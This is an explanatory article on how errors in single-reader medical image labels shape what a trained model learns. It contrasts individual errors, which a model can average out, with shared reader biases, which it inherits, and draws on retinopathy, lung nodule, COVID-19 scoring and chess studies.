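# Individual and shared reader errors in training labels: what a model averages out and what it inherits

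## How a single-reader label is made and what can go wrong in it

A medical imaging model is a program that takes an image of the body, such as a chest X-ray, CT scan or retinal photograph, and outputs a finding, such as whether a tumor is present, how severe a disease is or where an organ ends. To create the training data, radiologists, eye doctors or other trained people look at thousands of images and record what they see in each. A training procedure then adjusts the model until its output resembles those records. Each record is called a label, and the person who makes it is called a reader.

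In many training sets, only one reader looked at each image, so nobody caught that reader's mistakes and the model learned from them too. The model can still be more accurate than its readers, at least when the label errors are random. Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) show this in *Who Said What*, contrary to the intuition that the quality of the labels limits how accurate the model can be.

*MIDRC mRALE Mastermind Grand Challenge* (Armato, Drukker and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 contest in which outside teams trained programs to score the severity of COVID-19 on chest X-rays from 0 to 24. The training scores came from 22 radiologists, with a single radiologist scoring each image. The best program agreed with the answer key at a weighted kappa of 0.885, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The radiologists agreed with one another at only 0.68 to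 0.74. This comparison favors the program because the answer key was the median of three radiologists' scores, which is steadier than any one radiologist's score, and because the teams could add their own training data. The gap is therefore only a hint that the program did better than a typical radiologist.

Errors peculiar to one reader cancel when a model pools many labels, but the model learns the errors that most readers make on the same kind of image. AI researchers face the same question when they train a capable model, the "strong student", on labels from a less capable source, the "weak supervisor". They want to know when the student can become more accurate than the supervisor.

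### How readers divide the work

A model needs thousands of labeled images, and expert time is scarce. *Can Machine Learning Be Better than Biased Readers?* (Hibi, Zhu and Tyrrell, 2023) describes the common solution, in which the organizers split the images among several readers, each reader labels a share alone, and the organizers merge the shares into one training set without seeking a consensus. A label made this way is called a single-reader label. The labeling population is all the readers whose labels enter the training set.

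In the COVID-19 contest, the organizers gave each volunteer radiologist ten trial images that an experienced chest radiologist had already scored, and accepted only those who stayed close to the expert's scores. Software then assigned images at random to whoever logged in. Each of the 2,079 training images went to one radiologist, and each test image went to three. Armato and colleagues chose this arrangement to save the radiologists' time while recording their disagreement on the test images, which would decide the ranking. One radiologist scored 2 images and another scored 1,163, roughly a fifth of all the scores, so the second radiologist's habits had far more influence on the scores overall.

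Other projects also save effort by having one reader label each image. *A joint convolutional-recurrent neural network with an attention mechanism* describes a program for finding bleeding on head CT scans. The program's developers judged it impossible to have every image read twice. They argued that the effort should go into checking the test images, because a model tolerates "non-systematic" errors in its training labels, such as a slice that a reader skipped by accident. This argument depends heavily on the errors being non-systematic. For *MR-CT multi-atlas registration guided by fully automated brain structure segmentation with CNNs*, three radiologists with between three months and twelve years of experience outlined the brain and its fluid-filled ventricles on 220 head scans. Each scan was assigned at random to one of them, though a senior neuroradiologist reviewed the outlines afterwards.

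Some organizers do get a second opinion. Correia de Verdier, Saluja and colleagues (2026), in *The RSNA Intracranial Aneurysm (RSNA-ICA) Dataset*, recruited 65 radiologists from 20 countries to mark aneurysms (bulges in the brain's arteries), and each annotated about 87 cases on average. The hospitals that supplied the images had already labeled them from clinical reports. Where the two labels differed, the most accurate annotators reviewed the case and decided.

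### What a model learns and how people score it

A classifier is a model that assigns an image to a category. *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) describes how one learns to grade diabetic retinopathy, a disease in which diabetes damages the blood vessels of the retina. The five grades run from no disease to the most advanced form. The training procedure feeds the network a photograph, and the network computes a confidence between 0 and 1 for each grade. The procedure compares these numbers with the label, slightly changes the network's millions of internal settings so that the labeled grade would get a higher confidence, and moves on to the next photograph. A segmentation model, which draws outlines, learns in the same way but pixel by pixel, from a label that records whether the reader's outline enclosed each pixel. In both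 cases, the procedure has no access to the patient's actual condition, so it adjusts the model to match the labels whether they are right or wrong.

Evaluators judge the model against a reference standard, the answer they treat as correct. For a lung nodule, a small spot that may be an early cancer, the standard can come from a biopsy or a later scan, but it often comes from additional readers. Evaluators may take the majority vote of three or more readers, let a senior reader settle disagreements, or have a panel discuss each disputed image until everyone agrees. A reference standard can itself be wrong. *The effect of uncertainty in patient classification on diagnostic performance estimations* gives the example of several clinicians who all rely on the same deficient test. They will agree with one another, but their answers will tend to be wrong in the same direction.

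Two numbers summarize the accuracy of a reader or a model. Sensitivity is the share of truly positive images that it marks positive, and specificity is the share of truly negative images that it leaves unmarked. Suppose 100 scans out of 1,000 contain a nodule. A reader who marks 80 of those and 45 of the 900 clear scans has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. A model outputs a confidence, so its users have to choose the level above which an image counts as positive. Lowering that level raises sensitivity but reduces specificity.

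Readers also have such a level, although nobody sets it, and it can be high. Krause and colleagues had three retina specialists independently look for moderate or worse retinopathy. Measured against the consensus that the same three later reached in discussion, each had a specificity of 99% but a sensitivity of only 74.4% to 82.1%. Their majority vote had a sensitivity of 88.1%, so it missed 11.9% of the diseased images, which the group identified only after discussion.

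### The four parts of a label

Take a faint lung nodule, half hidden behind a rib on a chest X-ray. The nodule is real, and a later CT scan confirms it. A reader looks at the X-ray and records 1 for "nodule" or 0 for "no nodule". That label is a sum of four parts:

L_j(x) = f(x) + b(x) + d_j(x) + noise

Here x is the image, j is the reader, and L_j(x) is the label reader j gives to image x. The truth is f(x), which is 1 for this X-ray.

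The shared error, b(x), is the average label that the whole labeling population would give to this kind of image, minus the truth. Suppose a rib hides the nodule from most readers, and only 30% would mark it. The average label is then 0.3, and b(x) is 0.3 − 1 = −0.7. b(x) depends on the image, not on who reads it. The 30% is the image's call rate, the share of the labeling population that would mark it positive. For yes-or-no labels, the call rate equals f(x) + b(x). For an outline, each pixel has its own call rate.

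Measuring a call rate exactly would require showing the image to every reader, but a few readers give a rough estimate. In *Dosimetry and Comparison between Different CT Protocols*, four radiologists searched CT scans of a phantom, an artificial stand-in for the body, containing simulated nodules. Every nodule was known to be present, so f(x) was 1 for all of them. On the scans with the lowest radiation dose, all four radiologists found the same 52 of the 93 nodules, and all four missed another 25. Only 16 nodules were found by some radiologists and missed by others.

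The term d_j(x) is the lean of reader j, which is how far this reader's usual answer on such an image differs from the population's average. Some readers mark every doubtful shadow, while others mark only what they are sure of. The leans average to zero across the population by definition, because any nonzero average would be part of b(x). Individual leans can be large. In *National lung screening trial*, Pinsky, Gierada and colleagues (2013) counted how often each of 112 radiologists, who had all read at least 100 screening CT scans, reported a suspicious nodule in a person who received no cancer diagnosis within a year. The rates ran from 3.8% to 69.0%. Part of that spread comes from differences between the radiologists' patients, but even for two radiologists at the same center, the odds of a false alarm differed by a factor of 1.83 on average. Radiologists with more false alarms than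 the median also caught more of the cancers, 96.5% compared with 91.9% for those with fewer.

The remaining error is noise, the variation between one reader's own readings of the same image. The reader may be tired or interrupted, or may look at the rib a moment longer on one day than on another. To isolate noise, researchers have to show the same reader the same images twice. In *The clinical impact of observer variability in lung nodule classification*, five radiologists searched the same 15 chest CT scans of children with kidney tumors in two sittings six months apart.

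In a hypothetical example, an eager reader would mark the nodule behind the rib in half of all readings, and a cautious reader in one out of ten.

| Reading | f(x) | b(x) | d_j(x) | noise | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eager reader marks it | 1 | −0.7 | +0.2 | +0.5 | 1 |
| Eager reader misses it on another day | 1 | −0.7 | +0.2 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Cautious reader misses it | 1 | −0.7 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0 |

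The individual error is the sum of the last two parts, d_j(x) + noise. Averaged over all readers and readings, the squared error of a label is the square of the shared error plus the variance of the individual error. For this nodule that is 0.49 + 0.21 = 0.70, so most of the squared error is shared. The total matches the 70% of labels that are wrong.

In *Precision in the Face of Noise*, Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024) apply a very similar scheme to doctors who outline tumors for radiation treatment. The scheme comes from *Noise*, a 2021 book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. Bias is the average error. Level noise is one doctor's habit of drawing larger outlines than another, pattern noise is a doctor's particular way of outlining certain kinds of tumor, and occasion noise comes from passing causes such as fatigue. Level noise and the stable part of pattern noise correspond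 to d_j(x), and occasion noise to the last term. Bias corresponds less closely to b(x), because shared errors in opposite directions can cancel in a single average. If most readers mistake scars for nodules and also overlook faint nodules, their average error over all images may be close to zero while b(x) is far from zero for both kinds of image.

An equation like this can easily omit the error that readers share. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Probabilistic Medical Image Segmentation via Gaussian Process*, model each outline of the prostate on ultrasound as a reference value plus the annotator's own bias and variability. Their training procedure penalizes the model if the annotators' biases do not sum to zero, and the three estimated biases (0.265, −1.042 and 0.772) nearly do. A mistake that all three annotators make therefore has no term of its own and becomes part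 of the reference value, unless the clinician who corrected the annotators' majority outline noticed it. Hibi and colleagues call correcting a bias that all readers share "near impossible".

### How large the parts are

*Idiosyncratic biases in the perception of medical images* (Wang, Manassi and colleagues, 2022) reports all three kinds of error in one experiment. The researchers showed 13 radiologists a simulated tumor for half a second against a real mammogram, then had them adjust a second shape until it matched the first. Because the researchers had made the shapes, they knew the exact error on every trial. They split each radiologist's trials at random into two halves and compared the errors, shape by shape. The errors correlated at 0.37 between the two halves of the same radiologist's trials and at 0.22 between different radiologists.

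Without shared error, the correlation between different radiologists' errors would be near zero. Without personal leans, it would be about equal to the correlation within a single radiologist's errors, and without noise that second correlation would be close to 1. Reading the correlations as rough shares of the variance gives 22% for shared error, 15% for the individual radiologist and 63% for noise. The task was shape matching, not diagnosis, so the proportions may well be different in a clinic.

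In retinopathy grading, Guan and colleagues report that two experts who graded the same photograph on the five-grade scale agreed 55.4% of the time. An expert who graded a photograph again later agreed with their own earlier grade 70.7% of the time. Both figures look worse after allowing for chance, because two people assigning grades at random, in the proportions found in that training set, would agree on about 35% of the photographs. Noise is clearly a large part of the problem, since experts disagreed with their own earlier grades 29.3% of the time, compared with 44.6% for each other's grades. Neither figure measures shared error, because two experts who overlook the same lesion count as agreeing.

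### Where no correct answer exists

All of this assumes that there is a true answer f(x). There is one for the nodule. The X-ray may be too poor for anyone to tell a nodule from a blood vessel that runs toward the viewer, but the patient either has a nodule or does not, and a better scan can settle it. Other disagreements have no true answer. The three retina specialists in the study by Krause and colleagues found gray areas that the official definitions did not cover, such as whether a photograph with numerous hemorrhages showed moderate or severe disease. Many of their disagreements went away once they had agreed on finer definitions. Those definitions were a convention they had adopted, so it would be odd to say that one of them had been making errors until then.

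The same study also contains plenty of plain errors. The majority grade of three ophthalmologists differed from the specialists' consensus on 193 photographs, and the most common cause, at 36%, was missed microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in the vessels of the retina. Another 16% of the differences were over whether a spot was a microaneurysm or a hemorrhage. These are harder to classify as errors, because the spot is one or the other but a photograph may not show which. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* separates medical judgments by whether they can be checked. Some aim at a true value that later becomes known. Others have no true value, or none that anyone can observe, such as how a patient would have fared on the treatment the doctor did not choose.

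When an image is ambiguous in this second way, a call rate of 50% may contain no error and may be the most accurate description of the image anyone can give. This ambiguity also changes what it means for a model to outperform its readers. For the COVID-19 severity score, a radiologist calls each lung hazy, moderate or dense, and no biopsy can establish where hazy ends. A program that scores higher than the radiologists on this task is closer to the middle of radiologists' opinion than a single radiologist usually is.

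## Why errors peculiar to one reader cancel in training

Suppose readers miss 20% of a kind of lung nodule that is easy to see on an X-ray, because they are tired, hurried or looking at something else. A training set with single-reader labels will contain many such nodules, about 80% labeled 1 and 20% labeled 0. The training data doesn't show which labels are wrong, but a model trained on it can still learn to mark all of these nodules, which makes it more accurate on them than the readers were.

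### How training turns labels into a vote

Most classifiers train by minimizing cross-entropy, a penalty for having low confidence in the label the reader recorded. If the model's confidence that a nodule is present is q, the penalty is −log q when the label is 1 and −log(1 − q) when the label is 0. Cross-entropy penalizes overconfidence heavily. On an image with the label 0, the penalty is 1.6 for a confidence of 0.8 but 4.6 for a confidence of 0.99.

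Let c be the call rate for this kind of image. Over many images of the same kind, the average penalty is

−c log q − (1 − c) log(1 − q)

The derivative of the average penalty with respect to q is −c/q + (1 − c)/(1 − q), which equals zero only at q = c. The penalty is therefore lowest when the model outputs the call rate. For the clear nodule, with c = 0.8, the average penalty is 0.69 at a confidence of 0.5, 0.50 at 0.8 and 0.93 at 0.99.

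Of the four parts of a label, the readers' leans and the noise average to zero over many images, so the model learns the other two, f(x) + b(x), which is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 for this nodule. Averaging leaves the −0.2 in place, and it disappears only when a user turns the model's confidence into a yes-or-no answer. If the user counts every image above 0.5 as positive, the model marks every nodule of this kind. The 0.5 cutoff gives the answer most readers would give, like a majority vote, even though no two readers looked at the same image.

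Without the cutoff, the model would gain nothing over the readers. If it learned 0.8 and then marked a random 80% of these nodules, it would miss 20% of them, as the readers do. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves the same for any set of experts who share the labeling evenly and at random. A model that reproduces the mixture of their answers scores the average of their scores, which cannot be higher than the best expert's score.

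A simpler program shows how quickly the vote improves with the number of similar images. Suppose the program labels a new nodule by copying the label of the most similar training image. It will be wrong 20% of the time. If it takes the majority label of the five most similar images instead, it is wrong only when at least three of those five labels are wrong:

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058

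That is 5.8%. With 25 similar images, at least 13 labels would have to be wrong, which happens about 0.04% of the time. A neural network pools similar images in a comparable way, though it doesn't look them up. Each training step changes settings that the network uses for all images, so a label on one nodule also shifts the output for other nodules that look like it.

Errors peculiar to one reader can cancel even with one label per image, at least on average. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) proves that training on a single label drawn at random from an image's annotators has the same expected objective as training on the full spread of their labels. On a set of everyday photographs with many labels each, the two methods performed about equally well when the full spread was available. That experiment drew a new label for every photograph on each pass through the data, so a photograph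 with a wrong label on one pass could have a correct one on the next. If only one reader has labelled an image, its label stays the same throughout training, and only the labels on other images can outweigh an error in it.

### Who labels which image

The 0.04% figure assumes that the 25 labels are independent for a given kind of image, meaning that one reader's mistake does not make the next label any more likely to be wrong. *Learning From Noisy Labels By Regularized Estimation Of Annotator Confusion* (Tanno, Saeedi and colleagues, 2019) makes this assumption and a stronger one, that an annotator's error rate depends only on the true category and not on the particular image. The stronger assumption is clearly false for X-rays, since a nodule behind a rib is harder to see than one in open lung. The paper's method requires it to estimate each annotator's skill, but the vote does not, as long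 as most readers are right about each kind of image.

Errors are not independent when one reader labels many of the similar images. Suppose that 20% of readers never mark nodules of a certain kind and the other 80% always do, so the call rate is again 0.8. If 25 similar nodules each go to a different reader chosen at random, the majority label is wrong about 0.04% of the time. If all 25 go to one reader, it is wrong 20% of the time, because that reader marks either all of them or none.

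A real reader's individual error is part stable bias and part noise. In the shape-matching experiment by Wang and colleagues, the individual radiologist accounted for about 15% of the variance and noise for 63%. If those shares held for labels, the individual errors in two labels from the same reader on similar images would have a correlation of 15/78, or about 0.19. Averaging 25 labels from that reader would then reduce individual error only about as much as averaging between four and five labels from different readers (25/(1 + 24 × 0.19) ≈ 4.5).

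A reader who labels far more images than the others causes a milder form of this problem, because a model learns a weighted call rate in which each reader counts in proportion to the number of labels they gave. In the COVID-19 contest, one radiologist supplied roughly a fifth of all the scores. Collecting more images in the same proportions would not reduce the effect of that radiologist's bias, because the model would still learn about a fifth of it.

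Guan and colleagues tested a way to change those weights. Their retinopathy network had a separate output for each of the 30 ophthalmologists who graded at least 1,000 images, plus one for all the others together. Averaging the 31 predicted opinions equally gave an error rate of 21.86% on the five-grade scale, compared with 23.83% for a network trained on the doctors' average grade. Learning how much to count each predicted opinion during training reduced the error to 20.58%. The researchers expected a gain mainly because averaging discards information about who gave which grade, so the result doesn't show how much harm the unequal workloads had done.

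How the organizers assign images to labelers also matters. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) assumes that the organizers choose each worker at random, without regard to the image. The software in the COVID-19 contest did roughly that. Many hospitals could not, because a radiologist usually reads the scans from their own hospital.

Suppose three radiologists would mark 95%, 95% and 40% of a certain kind of nodule, and the model marks a nodule when its predicted call rate is above 0.5. If the organizers shuffle the images among the radiologists, the model learns a call rate of about 0.77 and marks all of these nodules. Suppose instead that each radiologist labels only images from their own hospital, and the third radiologist's hospital uses a different scanner that makes its X-rays look slightly different. The model can then learn a separate call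 rate of 0.4 for that hospital and miss every such nodule there, although the radiologist missed only 60%. More images from that hospital would not help, since the same radiologist would label them. Khetan and colleagues assigned their simulated workers at random, so their experiments don't measure how much damage this does in practice.

### Learning digits from wrong labels

Guan and colleagues gave an early demonstration of the vote in 2017. They took MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits whose correct labels are known, and replaced a share of the training labels with other digits chosen at random. They trained a simple neural network on 50,000 of these images and tested it on 10,000 others with correct labels.

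| Share of training labels that were wrong | Test error |
|---|---|
| None | 1.01% |
| 50% | 2.29% |
| 80% | 8.23% |

The researchers introduced these errors once, before training began, so an image of a 7 labeled 3 kept that label throughout. The network could recover only by learning from the other 7s. If the researchers had drawn new errors on every pass, the network would have seen many different labels for each image and could have averaged them.

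The model could learn from labels that were 80% wrong because the correct digit was still the most common label. The wrong labels were spread evenly over the other nine digits, so 20% of the labels for images of a 7 were 7, and each other digit made up 8.9%. If 90% of the labels were wrong, all ten digits would be equally common and there would be nothing to learn. This fits the sharp rise in test error that Guan and colleagues saw when they made the labels extremely unreliable.

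A yes-or-no reading has only one wrong answer, so it reaches the same point when 50% of the labels are wrong. The 80% result therefore doesn't imply that a nodule detector can learn from labels that are mostly wrong. Real readers also don't spread their mistakes evenly across the wrong answers. A reader who misgrades moderate retinopathy is more likely to call it mild or severe than to give it the most advanced grade.

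When each reader is right less than half the time, a majority vote is less accurate than a single reader. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008) showed this in *Get Another Label?* for several labels on the same item. If each reader is right 40% of the time, the majority of three is right only 35% of the time, and adding more readers lowers it further. The 50% threshold applies to each kind of image separately. Readers who are right about 95% of all X-rays can still be wrong about most nodules behind ribs, and voting would make the labels for those nodules worse.

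The digit result also shows that the network did not just memorize its labels. A network with enough adjustable settings can fit every training label, including the wrong ones. On a new image, it might behave like a program that copies the label of the most similar training image. With half the labels wrong, that program would be wrong about half the time, whereas the network was wrong 2.29% of the time.

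Memorizing is a greater danger for large networks. Guan and colleagues took several standard precautions with their much larger retinopathy network. They penalized large weights and overconfident outputs, randomly switched off parts of the network during training, and kept the version that did best on a separate set of images instead of training until the network fitted every label.

### How many noisy labels equal one clean label

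Even under ideal conditions, a model needs more noisy labels than clean ones. Guan and colleagues estimated how many more with mutual information, which measures how much knowing the label reduces uncertainty about the truth. If positive and negative images are equally common, a clean yes-or-no label carries 1 bit of information. A label that is wrong with probability e carries

1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

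At an error rate of 20%, a noisy label carries 0.278 bits of information, so one clean label carries as much as 1/0.278, or about 3.6, noisy ones. As the error rate increases, this number rises slowly at first and then very steeply.

| Share of yes-or-no labels that are wrong | Noisy labels equal to one clean label |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.9 |
| 20% | 3.6 |
| 30% | 8.4 |
| 40% | 34 |
| 50% | No number is enough |

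Guan and colleagues checked the rule on the digits with 80% of the labels wrong. A clean label for ten digits carries 2.3 nats (another unit of information), and each noisy label carried 0.044. They predicted that 60,000 noisy labels would train a model as well as about 1,148 clean ones, and about 1,000 clean labels gave similar results. The prediction was close, but this was a single check on an easy task with perfectly random errors.

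The number of noisy labels needed to match one clean label also depends on how common the finding is. If only 10% of images contain a nodule, and readers mislabel 20% of the images with a nodule and 20% of those without, one clean label is worth about 4.5 noisy ones. Khetan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion through a mathematical guarantee. For yes-or-no labels, the number of labels it requires grows with 1/(1 − 2e)², where e is the error rate. This factor is 2.8 at an error rate of 20% and 25 at 40%.

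These figures describe the training set as a whole, but much of the individual error can remain for a rare finding even when nearly all of it has cancelled for a common one. A collection of 100,000 X-rays could contain only five examples of an unusual nodule. If the model can learn about that nodule only from those five, and readers miss it 20% of the time, the vote will be wrong 5.8% of the time, however many ordinary nodules the collection contains.

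### One label on many images, or several labels on fewer

With a budget of 30,000 readings, organizers could label 30,000 images once each or 10,000 images three times each. Labeling more images yields more mutual information, because a second label on the same image partly repeats the first. At an error rate of 20%, three labels carry 0.83 bits in total if they are on three different images and 0.59 bits if they are on the same image. At 40%, the figures are nearly equal, at 0.087 and 0.084 bits. When labels are very noisy, labeling the same image repeatedly therefore loses little information, and the better choice depends on whether new images would still improve the model much.

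The experiments by Sheng and colleagues fit this pattern. The researchers added random errors to the labels in 12 data sets, none of them medical images, and trained decision trees, a simple kind of classifier. On a mushroom data set, with 100 starting examples and labels that were 60% accurate, getting more labels for the same examples improved the classifier more than labeling new ones. With 50 starting examples and labels that were 80% accurate, labeling new examples helped more. Fifty examples were too few to learn from even with perfect labels, so correcting their labels soon stopped helping.

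Whether to collect more labels per image or more images also depends on what an image costs. Sheng and colleagues tested a case where obtaining a new example costs three times as much as labeling it. With 60% labeling accuracy, taking the majority of five labels per example beat single labels on 11 of the 12 data sets and tied on the other. A researcher who has to recruit and scan each patient pays far more for the scan than for the reading, while a hospital with an archive of millions of scans pays almost nothing for another image.

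Khetan and colleagues proved that, when images are cheap and labels are expensive, labeling every image once is the best use of a large enough budget if workers are right at least 82.5% of the time. The proof covers yes-or-no labels and a particular training method, which first trains a model on the raw labels. The method then compares each worker's labels with the model's predictions to estimate how reliable the worker is, and retrains with more weight on labels from reliable workers. With only one label per image, the method can't compare two workers on the same image, but it can compare each worker with the model, whose predictions pool the labels from all of them.

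Khetan and colleagues ran experiments with much worse workers. In one, 100 simulated workers labeled everyday photographs in ten categories. On average, 20% of the workers were always right and the rest guessed at random, so only about 28% of the labels were correct. For a fixed total number of labels, one label per photograph still gave the lowest error. The result was similar with a fixed total of 1.2 million simulated labels on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

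The advantage partly depends on the method used to judge workers. When Khetan and colleagues used an older method that relies only on workers' agreement with one another, accuracy improved as they increased the number of labels per photograph from one to five. That method cannot distinguish good workers from bad ones if no two of them label the same image.

Another experiment used real labels from MS-COCO, a collection of photographs in which crowd workers had marked which of 80 kinds of object were present. With a budget of 35,000 labels, one label per photograph was again the best choice. In a separate comparison using all nine labels for every photograph, a model trained on the majority vote scored 0.433 on F1, a measure that combines missed objects and false alarms, and the paper's method scored 0.451. A model trained on the collection's final annotations scored 0.512. Nine labels should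 have removed much of the individual error, so some of the remaining gap may come from objects that most workers overlooked.

*Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* (2025) argues that when labels are expensive, as when a specialist reads a medical image, choosing the right expert for each image is more practical than paying for several opinions. As a compromise, Sheng and colleagues repeated labels only for examples on which both the existing labels and the model were uncertain. At 60% labeler accuracy, this gave an average test accuracy of 79.5% across the 12 data sets, compared with 73.7% when they spread the extra labels evenly. *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations* (2026) found that methods that get several labels for a chosen item tended to beat those that rely on the single best annotator.

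*Deep Active Re-Labeling* (2026) treats asking the same expert again as equivalent to asking several annotators. This avoids recruiting more experts, but the two are equivalent only if the expert's errors are purely random. A reader with a consistent bias will tend to repeat the same mistake. The ophthalmologists in the study by Guan and colleagues agreed with their own earlier grades more often than with each other's, so a second reading by the same doctor would have added less information than a reading by a colleague.

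### A chess program that beat its players

Chess provides a test with real human errors, made by many thousands of people who mostly faced different positions. Zhang and colleagues trained language models to continue the written records of games from Lichess, a chess website where every player has a skill rating. Each model had 50 million parameters and was given no rules, no picture of the board and no ratings. One model trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on those by players up to 1300, and a third on those by players up to 1500. Each then played 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three levels of difficulty. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

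In this experiment, the temperature served the same purpose as the 0.5 cutoff. It controls how a model picks from the possible moves. At a temperature of 1, the model plays each move about as often as it predicts the human players played it. As the temperature approaches zero, it almost always plays the most likely move. Suppose that in some position 40% of players would find the best move, and 10% would make each of six different blunders. The model would blunder about 60% of the time at a temperature of 1, but would almost always play the best move at a temperature near zero.

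At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a level of about 1500, well above anyone in their training data. To find the source of the gain, the researchers used Stockfish to evaluate the moves from 100 games by the 1000 model. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the model's estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per position, mostly because of large gains in a few positions. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%. One would expect these results if weak players mostly play reasonable moves but occasionally blunder, and do not all blunder in the same way.

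The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, and Zhang and colleagues think this is because its data were not diverse enough. In positions that occurred more than 100 times in a sample of a million games, they found that moves varied most among players rated up to 1000 and least among those rated up to 1500. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles one rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that the same does not hold between 1500 and 2000. Stronger players have fewer scattered errors left to cancel, and more of their remaining weakness comes from things none of them know.

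That explanation is plausible, but three models are weak evidence for it. The other two models also ended up near 1500, so the limit could equally come from the size of the models or from playing without a board. Variety of moves is also an imperfect measure of independent error, since players may choose different moves when several are equally good.

The model must also have pooled players' moves across different positions. After about move 15, almost every position in the data is unique, so a model rarely has several players' moves from the same position to count. A medical model trained on single-reader labels is in the same situation.

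Zhang and colleagues added a small simulation that is even closer to medical labeling. Five simulated experts each sorted data points into ten categories using a slightly distorted version of the correct rule. A random expert labeled each of 10,000 points, and a simple model trained on the results. The model did better than the best expert when the experts' distortions were large and the temperature was low. Because the experts' errors were stable leans rather than momentary slips, this result supports the idea that leans also cancel when organizers assign the work at random. The researchers also found that lowering the temperature improved language models' answers to reading questions, but that test did not compare the models with the people who wrote their training data.

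Some of the same researchers later extended the work to other ways a model can surpass its sources. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) invented many facts about fictional people and places and simulated experts who wrote about them. In the experiment on voting, each expert knew 20% of the facts and held a random false belief about each of the rest. A model trained on text by 100 such experts answered over 80% of the questions correctly when it always gave its most likely answer. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts' 20%. As with the digits, the correct answer could win with only about 20 votes out of 100 because the wrong answers were scattered.

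Abreu and colleagues point out that real people often share misconceptions, so their errors are rarely so well scattered. They therefore studied a different route, in which experts write mostly about what they know. For two experts a and b, a model that merely reproduces the mixture of their answers can beat both only if

E[(r_a(x) − r_b(x)) × (g(a|x) − g(b|x))] > 0

Here r_a(x) is how well expert a does on item x, g(a|x) is the probability that the training answer for x comes from expert a, and E is the average over all test items. The condition requires each expert to supply more of the answers on the items where that expert is better. Random assignment makes g(a|x) and g(b|x) equal, so the left side is zero and the model can outperform the experts only through a vote.

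A chest radiologist might be right on 95% of chest images and 70% of bone images, and a bone radiologist might have the opposite strengths. On an even mix of images, each is right 82.5% of the time. If each labels 90% of the images in their own specialty and 10% in the other, the training labels are right 92.5% of the time, and a model that reproduces them is already better than either radiologist. The model learns the habits of whoever labels a particular kind of image, so assigning images by content helps only if the readers are good at the kinds they are given. This is also why it did harm to have a poor reader label all of one hospital's images.

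In the simulations, this route worked even when each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. The model was almost perfectly accurate when there were enough experts and they wrote mainly about their own areas. Its accuracy fell as the experts wrote more about subjects they did not know. Abreu and colleagues also tested questions that no single expert could answer, which required combining facts from two experts' areas. The model answered 34% of these correctly, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. When it could write out the intermediate step, it answered over 60% correctly.

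## Why errors most readers share become the training target

Pooling many labels cancels individual error but leaves the shared error, b(x), in what the model learns. For a yes-or-no finding, b(x) is the negative of the readers' miss rate when the finding is present and their false-alarm rate when it is absent. For a measurement, such as cyst volume, b(x) is the average amount by which readers overestimate or underestimate it.

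### A bias that more labels cannot remove

Suppose every reader overestimates a cyst's volume by 3 milliliters on average, and each reader's readings scatter around that inflated value with a standard deviation of 8 milliliters. The typical (root-mean-square) error of one reading is then √(3² + 8²), or about 8.5 milliliters.

A model that predicts measurements commonly trains by minimizing the squared difference between its output q and the label. Over many images of the same kind, the average penalty is

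(q − f(x) − b(x))² + v

where v is the variance of the individual error. The penalty is lowest when q equals f(x) + b(x), which is 3 milliliters too high. If the model pools n independent labels, its expected squared error is b(x)² + v/n.

| Labels pooled | Typical error (ml) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8.5 |
| 10 | 3.9 |
| 100 | 3.10 |
| 1,000 | 3.01 |

The model is much more accurate than any of its readers, but it has their full shared bias. Going from 100 labels to 1,000 barely changes its error, because the extra labels only give a more precise estimate of the readers' average answer, which is wrong by 3.

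A consistent bias can also turn an occasional mistake into one the model always makes. Suppose doctors drain cysts larger than 60 milliliters. A cyst of 58 milliliters doesn't qualify, but its average reading is 61. A single reader will measure it above 60 about 55% of the time, while the model, which has learned to predict the average reading, will do so every time.

Some models train on the absolute difference instead, so they learn the median label rather than the mean. A few wild readings or typing errors usually have little effect on the median, but a bias that raises every reading by 3 also raises the median by 3.

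The same is true of outlines. If readers' borders scatter evenly around the true edge of a tumor, half of the readers include a pixel exactly on that edge, and a cutoff of 0.5 recovers the edge. If every reader draws the border 2 millimeters too far out, the same cutoff gives a border that is also 2 millimeters too far out. Vorontsov and Kadoury (2021), in *Label noise in segmentation networks*, call this kind of error biased, because nobody can work out the correct outlines from the distribution of the wrong ones.

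### How a vote can lose the subtle lesions

For yes-or-no findings, a cutoff of 0.5 removes the shared error if most readers are right, as they were about the easy nodules, but it marks a lesion as absent if most readers miss it.

Suppose a set of images contains 100 clear lesions with a call rate of 0.9 and 50 subtle ones with a call rate of 0.3. The average reader finds 90 of the clear lesions and 15 of the subtle ones, which is 70% of the total. A model that has learned these call rates exactly and uses a cutoff of 0.5 marks all 100 clear lesions and none of the subtle ones, which is 67% of the total. The miss rate for subtle lesions rises from 70% for the average reader to 100% for the model.

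Beyond a certain number, adding labels makes this worse. The table shows the result if the model assigns each case the majority label from a given number of independent labels on similar images.

| Labels in each vote | Clear lesions found (of 100) | Subtle lesions found (of 50) | Share of all lesions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 15 | 70% |
| 3 | 97.2 | 10.8 | 72% |
| 5 | 99.1 | 8.2 | 71.5% |
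| 25 | 100 | 0.9 | 67.2% |
| No limit | 100 | 0 | 66.7% |

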